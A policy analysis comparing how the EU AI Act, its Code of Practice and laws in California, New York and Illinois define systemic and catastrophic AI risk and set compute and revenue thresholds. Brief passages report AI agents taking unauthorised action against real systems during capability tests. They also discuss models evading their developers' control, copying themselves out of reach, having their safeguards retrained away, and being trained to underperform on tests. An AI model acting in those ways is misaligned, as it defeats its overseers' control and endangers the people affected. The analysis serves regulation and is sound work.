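Hacker and colleagues prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the middle one prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and it fits Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. The Act also links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if merely producing text were enough. Their other argument, that the Code defines capabilities narrowly, is weaker because the Code's list includes handling several kinds of media, which many ordinary models can do, and capabilities that could cause serious and persistent breaches of fundamental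 rights.

Oddly, the middle reading might give a provider a clearer duty to assess its model's power consumption than its tendency to mislead people. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 invented 40% of the references it supplied for reviews of research, and the more advanced GPT-4 invented 29%. If better models invent less, falsehood is not specific to the most advanced models, unless their remaining errors are so convincing that people act on them more often. Electricity use qualifies more easily, because the most advanced models use disproportionately more of it.

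### Fundamental rights, the market and the case for a narrow class

Hacker and colleagues object that the Code sidelines fundamental rights. The Code lists discrimination as an example of a possible risk, but none of its four specified risks is a risk to fundamental rights as such, though one of them, manipulation, partly concerns those rights. Providers can therefore argue that discrimination is not systemic in their case, which they cannot do for cyberattacks. The legal text allowed a different choice, since Recital 110 mentions harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy in the same passage as weapons and cyberattacks.

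They also object to the condition of a significant impact on the Union market. If this is read as purely economic, it could exclude grave harm to dignity or democracy that has little measurable effect on trade. They prefer to read "Union market" as including the rights and rules that structure the market, and would eventually delete the condition. They point out that the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis in the EU treaties and no such condition. The objection is sound in principle, but accepting it would change few results, because mass discrimination distorts hiring and lending, and a pandemic or a blackout affects trade. Political manipulation is harder to classify, because a distorted election may leave the market functioning normally.

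The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter defend a narrower scope. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they say the definition centers on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They want the Commission to announce that it will enforce the duties only for such risks.

Reversibility is a good argument for focusing supervision on the most dangerous models. A court can compensate someone whom a bank wrongly refused a loan, and regulators can learn from early cases. An engineered pandemic could do irreversible harm before regulators learned from it, so testing before release is most valuable for harms of that kind. Staff are also scarce. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and a unit that had to supervise every widely used model would have less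 time for the most dangerous ones.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, expect wide use to cause harm mainly through bias. A popular chatbot that always argued against regulating AI, for example, could shift public opinion a little with each conversation. They consider such risks less severe because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. However, they think these harms are almost certainly happening already, while experts disagree about how likely catastrophic misuse is. They also warn that including widely used but weaker models would burden more providers and could dilute the Act's focus.

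Some of the systemic-risk duties, such as protecting a model from theft, would do little about bias. But Röttger and colleagues found that most of the duties in the Code's third draft were general enough to cover it, since a provider can report tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. The case for a narrow class of systemic risks therefore rests mainly on priorities and resources.

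Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may have good reasons to limit the duties to certain models, such as sparing small companies or concentrating enforcement, but they want the Act to separate that choice from the definition of systemic risk. This is their most useful proposal, because the EU could then keep heavy duties for a dozen companies without implying that every other model is harmless to society, and could address harm from widely used models through separate, lighter rules.

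### Why publishing a model's weights matters

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If a company keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, it can monitor for misuse, close an attacker's account and quickly replace a flawed version. Once it publishes the weights, other people hold copies that it cannot change or delete. The Code may require a provider that finds a risk unacceptable to withdraw or recall the model. If the weights are already public, withdrawal or recall can only stop new downloads from the provider's own site.

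Reversibility applies both to the harm and to its source. Nobody can undo a death, but a company can sometimes prevent further deaths by shutting down the model that contributed to it. Publishing the weights takes away that option and makes safeguards easier to remove, because users can retrain a model that refuses dangerous requests until it complies. Recital 110 lists release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk, and the Code requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the provider releases the model. As one precaution, the Code suggests withholding the weights at first and watching how people use the model.

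The Code's security rules follow the same logic. A provider must protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. This duty doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief could download the better model instead. As a result, when one company publishes the weights of a very capable model, other companies may no longer have to protect many weaker ones.

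Publication also makes a model easier to correct. Independent researchers can examine it closely, and a business can repair a bias without waiting for the original developer. If an equally capable model is already public, publishing another adds little risk. The case against publication is strongest for a new capability that one person could use to cause grave harm. According to the comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues, incident rules don't yet provide a way to escalate a case on the ground that its harm would be irreversible.

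### Applying the tests to three cases

Suppose most lenders in a country use the same general-purpose model to summarise loan applications, and it describes applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly less favourably. The harm is broad and passes down the value chain as Article 3(65) describes. It also affects the market, because creditworthy people cannot borrow. Reversibility is less clear. The provider can correct the model for every lender at once, and rejected applicants can apply again, although some will have lost the house they wanted. Hacker and colleagues treat discrimination as irreversible because a model update cannot undo the exclusion people have suffered. By that standard, even one employer's discrimination would be irreversible, so the Code's criterion of extraordinary effort, resources or time distinguishes between cases better.

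The bias may not be specific to advanced models. Hacker and colleagues review mixed evidence. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. They add that the most advanced models are more widely used and more trusted by their users, but lenders may well choose an older, cheaper model. If the model is already in the systemic-risk class, its provider should consider discrimination when listing risks. Otherwise, Article 55 does not apply, and the law relies on the high-risk rules for each lender's credit-scoring system. The provider's duties therefore depend on how the model performs in other areas, even though the harm is systemic in the ordinary sense.

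An older image model that turns ordinary photographs into sexual images of real people scores higher on several tests. The harm to each victim is serious, one user can target hundreds of people, and victims can rarely remove every copy of an image. If the developer published the model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model either. Yet the risk fails the specificity test, because older models already cause this harm and newer ones add little to it. Hacker and colleagues cite such models as evidence that tying systemic risk to frontier models is a mistake.

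Adding these models to the systemic-risk class would not help much, since the original developer may no longer control them. A ban on nudification covers the people who offer the apps today, and the Digital Services Act covers the large platforms where the images circulate. The AI Act's ban came more than two years after the Act entered into force, and until then a severe and well-documented harm fell outside both the Act's prohibitions and its systemic-risk class.

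A frontier model that can break into well-defended networks meets nearly every test. Cyber offence is one of the four specified risks, and the danger is specific to advanced models as long as older ones cannot do the same. Attacks can be fast, one person can launch many at once, and a breach at a software supplier can spread to its customers. Such a model may also act without a malicious user. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

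Reversibility still varies from one attack to another. A company with good backups may restore its files in days, but a hospital cannot make stolen medical records secret again. The balance between attack and defence also matters, and the Code lists it as a source of risk. Because the same model can find flaws for both attackers and defenders, a provider might give network defenders access first and release the model more widely once they have had time to fix the flaws. After the wider release, the provider could still close an attacker's account if it had kept the weights private, but if it had published them, attackers could keep using the model against any network whose owner was slow to install the fixes. The model would be in the same legal class either way, because the Act has no grade above systemic risk.

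## Defining catastrophe by deaths and damage

The EU's definition of systemic risk gives no number of victims and no sum of money. American state legislators have written both into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

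- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by deception) if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition has three exclusions. The first is information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the American term for a general-purpose model. A developer can therefore rely on this exclusion if a textbook contains similar information, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation planned with a model would not count, however many people it killed. The third is harm that a model causes in combination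 with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. If a cyberattack cost a bank $300 million and reduced its stock market value by $40 billion, only the $300 million would count towards the threshold. The Act doesn't define "serious injury", "material" or "incident", and the meaning of any of these terms could decide a case.

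A model that meets the EU's test moves into a class with heavier duties. In California, training compute determines which models the law covers, and the definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the developer must write about in its safety framework and its reports to the state. The definition also determines what safety staff can report without retaliation. For this protection, SB 53 replaces "frontier model" in the definition with "foundation model", so an employee of a frontier developer is also protected when warning about its smaller models.

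### From SB 1047 to a common definition

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Its threshold for "critical harm" was "mass casualties", which it did not quantify, or in most cases at least $500 million in damage. It also covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed also used the term "critical harm" but defined it numerically. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, and had no catch-all category. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes an earlier draft of SB 53 with a similar threshold of more than 100 people, which legislators later halved.

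New York then adopted California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) matches California's in its numbers, routes, exclusions and treatment of share values.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* has the same thresholds and single-incident rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, names only these three states as having enacted frontier AI laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The duties do differ, since only Illinois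 requires yearly outside audits, but the three states agree on the definition of harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they have set a de facto national standard.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more | More than 50 |
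| Damage | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
| Crimes by a model acting alone | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Evading control as a separate route | No | No | Yes |
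| Catch-all for comparable harms | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |

New York's amendment widened the definition in one way and narrowed it in another. A chemical weapon attack that injured 60 people would not have met the old threshold but meets the new one. Six such attacks that injured 20 people each would together have met the old threshold, with 120 victims, but none meets the new one.

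The current laws also cover fewer ways of causing harm. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in which a model gave a person precise instructions. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack that does $2 billion in damage to a power company. The developer could argue that the criminal's direction was meaningful human oversight. If that argument succeeded, the definition would exclude one of the most widely discussed dangers of these models.

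The definition also excludes most accidents. If a model that set drug doses in a hospital seriously injured 60 patients in one night, the injuries would probably not count as murder or assault, which generally require a guilty state of mind, and the model would not have evaded anyone's control. The earlier texts covered acts that would be crimes of gross negligence, which is closer to this case.

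The definition now matters less. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a dispute about the definition could have determined whether a product was legal. The current state laws have no such ban. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

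### One incident with 51 casualties, or ten with 20

Suppose a terrorist group makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a frontier model and kills or seriously injures 51 people in one attack. The attack passes California's threshold of more than 50 people in a single incident. If ten unrelated groups instead used the same model to make the same agent over a year, and each attack killed or seriously injured 20 people, none of the attacks would pass the threshold, even though the total would be 200.

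Slow financial losses raise the same problem. Suppose a model, acting without human oversight, tricks people into sending it $5 million a day for a year, for a total of $1.825 billion. If each day's thefts are a separate incident, the largest is 0.5% of SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but if the whole campaign is one incident, it passes the threshold on day 201. SB 53 doesn't specify which reading applies, and a court might look at whether one plan or one operator connected the thefts. SB 1047 avoided this question for attacks on critical infrastructure by referring to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

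The example of the ten attacks overstates the gap, because the definition covers the risk of a large incident, even if none has happened. A developer whose model could help with ten small attacks has to consider whether one of them might turn out much worse. If one in twenty such attacks harmed more than 50 people, the chance that at least one of the ten would do so is about 40%, which few people would call immaterial. For weapons, then, the single-incident rule may exclude little when a developer assesses risk in advance, although it could still exclude most of the attacks that occur.

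The rule matters more for harms that only occur in small amounts. But the definition would exclude many of these even without the rule, because they don't involve any of the listed routes or don't cause the listed kinds of injury.

| Harm over one year | Total | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Without the single-incident rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nerve-agent attack with a model's expert help | 51 casualties | Yes | Yes |
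| Ten unrelated attacks of the same kind | 200 casualties | Only if a single attack with more than 50 casualties is also foreseeable | Yes |
| Fraud by a model acting alone, $5 million a day | $1.825 billion | Only if the campaign counts as one incident | Yes |
| A chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves | 300 deaths | No | No, because no listed route applies |
| A biased hiring tool | 100,000 wrongful rejections | No | No, because nobody dies, suffers serious injury or loses property |

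A reasonable argument for the single-incident rule is that, without it, a model could pass the threshold mainly because many people use it. If 500 million people each lost an average of $3 a year to thefts that a model carried out on its own, the total would be $1.5 billion, even though hardly anyone would notice the loss. That would be a serious consumer problem, and in the EU it might well count as systemic, but it would not be an emergency. California and Illinois put emergency management agencies in charge of their laws, and these agencies are better equipped for a sudden disaster than for a long series of small frauds. The argument is weaker in New York, where the Department of Financial Services is in charge.

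A legislature could also choose a middle option that adds together incidents involving the same model and the same route within twelve months, but leaves out losses below a minimum size. This rule would count the ten attacks but not the $3 thefts.

### The case for a number

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* praises the catastrophic-risk standard for turning an abstract argument over AI safety into a concrete duty of care that courts and regulators can assess. "Duty of care" is too strong, since SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their own rules and follow them. But the standard does give courts and regulators something concrete to assess. A court can count the injured and add up repair bills far more easily than it can decide whether a model has had a significant impact on the EU market.

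A numerical threshold also limits what officials can do with the law. A commenter on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, imagined a governor who wanted to shut down the chatbot Grok over political posts that the governor called a threat to democracy. The commenter thought the attorney general would probably lose in court because the bill was so specific about weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties and $500 million in damage.

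SB 1047 was a weaker example than the commenter suggested, because an official could have tried to bring the posts under its catch-all clause for comparable harms. SB 53 has no such clause. To treat offensive speech as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, an attorney general would have to show a foreseeable incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and connect it to one of the law's three routes.

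SB 53's threshold of 50 people is much easier to apply after an incident than before one. A developer about to release a model must estimate whether a sufficiently large incident is foreseeable and material, and the law gives no minimum probability. One company could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly attack as material while another dismissed it.

SB 53 also sets only one threshold, so an accident that injures 51 people and a pandemic that kills five million fall into the same "catastrophic" category. Developers may set several tiers in their own frameworks, but the law does not require them to.

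The damage threshold will also fall in real terms, because SB 53 fixes it at $1 billion, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys today, so smaller disasters would gradually come within the definition. California's yearly review of the law's definitions does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

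### Reversibility and harm to institutions

Counting casualties and damage leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm. Suppose a model acting alone attacks a factory's control system and starts a fire that does $1.1 billion of damage. The fire passes the threshold, even if insurers pay and the owner rebuilds within two years. Suppose instead that the model breaks into a national health service and publishes every patient's records. Nobody can undo that, but there may be no deaths or injuries. Since property can be intangible, lawyers could argue about what a published diagnosis is worth, but the result would depend on that valuation and not on whether the disclosure is permanent.

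Loss of control has a similar problem. A model that copied itself onto thousands of computers around the world might be impossible to recall, and this would count as evading its developer's control. But under the definition, even an irreversible escape is a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

Harm to institutions is even harder to fit into a definition based on deaths and damage. The EU's Code of Practice always requires providers to assess four risks, and harmful manipulation is the only one with no equivalent in SB 53. A model that misled millions of voters could change who governs a state without killing anyone or destroying any property. Fake evidence could also reduce public confidence in the courts, and that harm would have no obvious monetary value.

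Adding harm to democracy or public trust to the definition would give officials the kind of discretion that the LessWrong commenter's imaginary governor wanted, and a disclosure law may be better without it. Reversibility would be easier to add. Legislators could name a few events that are very hard to reverse, such as a model copying itself beyond its developer's reach, and treat a material risk of them as catastrophic regardless of casualties. SB 53 already takes a similar approach by counting certain kinds of deception by a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

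### Federal proposals and the White House accord

In June 2026 members of Congress circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that wording, the harm from the ten nerve-agent attacks could be added together, and so could the losses from a year of thefts.

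On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes it as a national, risk-based framework. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

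Transformer compared the revised bill with two other proposals, neither of which has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The approval requirement would apply before any harm occurred. Liability usually follows harm and could in principle arise from harm to a single person. Limits on capability growth would address how quickly the danger is increasing, which a count of casualties cannot measure.

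The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord's title does not single out unusually powerful systems. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. These commitments concern how each company manages risk, and companies could meet all of them without agreeing on how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

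All three congressional proposals would let the government block dangerous models, so a disputed definition could have far greater consequences for a developer than it does under the state laws. A developer in California that underestimates a risk may publish a poor report, but a federal regulator that misjudged a risk could approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. The regulator would also have to decide before anyone had been hurt, using evidence such as the model's training compute or its results in tests of dangerous capabilities.

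## Applying compute and revenue thresholds

To judge a model before it can hurt anyone, a regulator needs a test that works before release, and ideally before training. The EU, California and New York use training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a chip that leading developers used in 2024, would need almost 800 years to do that much arithmetic at 40% of its top speed.

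### Why legislators count arithmetic

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for using training compute as a measure. Developers can estimate it in advance, because they have to plan how many chips to use and for how long. Outsiders can check it, at least roughly, without learning how the model works. It rises with cost, so a high threshold excludes most small companies. It also rises with capability, although the link is loose.

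Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models showing that those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next word, which is most of what such models learn to do in training. Compute only weakly predicts a model's average score across many tests, and it is a poor predictor of performance on any single task. An official who knows only that a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train can reasonably guess that it is good at many things, but she can't tell whether it could help someone make a virus.

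The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. Test scores measure capability directly, but nobody can run the tests until the model exists, and a developer could train it to do badly on them. A threshold in dollars would be easier to understand, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. But companies could argue over whether salaries and failed experiments count. The price of computation also falls by about a quarter annually, so a fixed sum would buy more training each year.

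Outside regulators have difficulty checking a developer's compute figures. They can compare the developer's chip records with its figures for the model's size and training data, and a tenfold mismatch would suggest false reporting. But the developer supplies both sets of figures, so it could avoid detection by falsifying them consistently. Cloud companies keep separate records of how many chips a customer used, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and a cloud company may belong to the same group as the developer.

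### Where the thresholds are

| Jurisdiction | Training compute | Further test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | Probably a general-purpose model, with the basic duties |
| EU | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, which leads to the systemic-risk class |
| California, New York | More than 10^26 operations | None beyond being a foundation model | The developer is a "frontier developer" |
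| California, New York | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | The developer is a "large frontier developer", with the fullest duties |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP in the draft decree | Other technical indicators | Safety duties for "high-performance AI" |

The lowest figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which use it as a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP still does not count if it only transcribes speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may count.

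The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in the systemic-risk class. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a covered model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law however dangerous it is. New York uses the same threshold as California, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Both states count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which matters because some newer training methods replace floating-point multiplication with simpler arithmetic.

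South Korea's position is less clear. According to the law firm Cooley, the science ministry's notice of the draft decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP or more. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government would finalise the decree largely as drafted, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the decree the president signed on 21 January 2026 omits drafted provisions on safety and providers' duties.

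Officials still described training compute as one of the criteria when the law took effect the next day. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met them. That would be surprising if compute were the only criterion. The AI company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips by July 2024, and at 40% of top speed such a cluster could do 10^26 operations in 29 days. Either the other criteria exclude some very large models, or officials lacked good figures for those models. A developer planning for the Korean market should therefore treat 10^26 operations as a warning that the safety duties may apply, and ask the ministry. The government promised at least a year without investigations or penalties, so the developer has some time to ask.

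### The revenue test

California adds a revenue test because some companies that train a very large model are still small businesses. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the test by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary.

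Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, earns $100 million in 2026 and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer, so it must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. But it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. If its revenue rose to $2 billion in 2027, those two duties would not begin until January 2028.

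This start-up could easily afford the training. At $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million in computation, far less than $500 million. A young company can spend investors' money on a model long before the model brings in revenue.

New York's first version of the RAISE Act avoided this problem by measuring spending. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It defined a "large developer" as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computation for such models, the legal publisher JD Supra reported. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's, according to Morrison Foerster.

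Revenue is a practical threshold because companies already calculate it for their accounts, and it gives some idea of whether they can afford a compliance department. But spending on computation was a better guide to which companies are building the most powerful models, and New York dropped that test mainly to match California.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, the model uses each of its parameters, or weights, in about one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters after the prediction takes about twice as many, so the total is six per parameter for each token:

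**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a useful historical example because Meta published unusually full details about it. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion and by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to others in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used passages of 131,000. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed count that includes this computation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more. Both figures are about four times the EU threshold and less than half the American one. The EU would therefore presume that the model poses systemic risk, while in California the model would not make Meta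 a frontier developer.

In the other method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the number of seconds they ran, and the share of their top speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of top speed, they would have needed about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and at 20%, 134 days. Language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60%, so a developer that guesses this share can get the total badly wrong.

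The two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for 23 models with enough published information to use both. A model could therefore be estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, on either side of the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and take their geometric mean, which here is about 9.4 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The European Commission lets providers choose any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

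The short formula can mislead for some designs. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count toward training compute. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below every systemic or frontier threshold. If it used all trillion parameters for every token, it would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above all of those thresholds.

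The formula can also miss computation between updates. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, spent about 5.4 × 10^13 operations searching for each move during training and about 10^11 learning from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the operations. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but developers now train language models on the models' own attempts at problems. The hardware method counts this computation automatically, as long as it runs on the developer's own chips.

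### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which the Act's preamble describes as covering activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission tells providers to count everything that contributes to those capabilities, and gives examples:

| Counts towards the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
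| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI model. A developer that generates 100 private examples and keeps the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave most synthetic data out of the count, because a developer can reuse it for other models and nobody can reliably trace how much computation went into it. That would be difficult under the current preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The exemption for public data may produce odd results, since a developer could lower its count by publishing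 the data first.

The disagreement is bigger for combined models. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the total under the European Commission's approach is at least 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25, because joining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could use their rule to hide computation. This tenfold difference is far larger than any error from the measuring methods, so the choice of what to count can matter more than how precisely it is measured.

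Training after the main run, known as post-training, counts toward the compute thresholds in the EU and in both states. It used to be a small share of training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Llama's post-training took about 1% of the main run's compute, whereas DeepSeek used roughly 20% of its training budget for R1 on post-training. If that share keeps growing, a model that is below a threshold when its main run ends may cross it months later.

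### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that others have built. The European Commission generally treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold.

If a company modifying a model doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. When a company exceeds the one-third threshold in modifying a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models.

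The Commission uses a proportion because training on the same new data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. The rule therefore treats similar changes to both in the same way, but it can leave a gap. If a company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24 itself, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission. If a different company adds the same amount, the addition equals only 22% of the original compute, so that company doesn't become a provider even though the resulting model has crossed the threshold.

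A more serious weakness is that small modifications can matter a great deal. When the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model to give answers that people prefer, this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original training compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Retraining a model to ignore its safeguards would probably also take far less than a third of the original compute, yet it might change how dangerous the model is more than a large amount of ordinary training would.

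### Two weeks to notify

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks once its model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method.

People can disagree about when a developer "knows." It may order chips a year in advance without having settled the model's size. Erben and colleagues set out six stages at which a developer learns more, from planning the infrastructure to finishing training. They recommend notification when the developer commits its chips to the main training run, because by then it has tested the design on a small scale and fixed the plan. They place this between a few days and four weeks before training starts. They also suggest a fuller report after training and another when the model is final, since the developer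 can say little in the first notice about a model that doesn't exist yet.

The European Commission similarly says that providers should estimate the total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total for as long as they develop the model.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% of top speed would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days, well within the two-week notice deadline. A developer that committed its chips the day before such a run could therefore cross the threshold and still give notice on time. Large runs have typically taken months, so the Commission would usually be notified before training finished, but it would have little chance to prepare beforehand.

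Some developers may stop training models in separate runs and instead update one model continuously. They would then have no single moment of commitment, so Erben and colleagues suggest tying the notice to the decision to follow a training plan that will exceed the threshold within a set time. Under California's simpler definition, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using enough computation, whether or not it has yet done so.

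### Small models with borrowed abilities

Compute is a poor guide to danger when a developer can get the same capability from less training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that earlier research identified four ways to do this while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an already trained model, or let a model do more computation when people use it.

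Fine-tuning can improve a model at a narrow task with little compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, further training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on good synthetic examples raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. Small models still seemed less flexible than large ones across different subjects, which supports using compute to find generally capable models, but someone planning an attack may need a model with only one dangerous skill.

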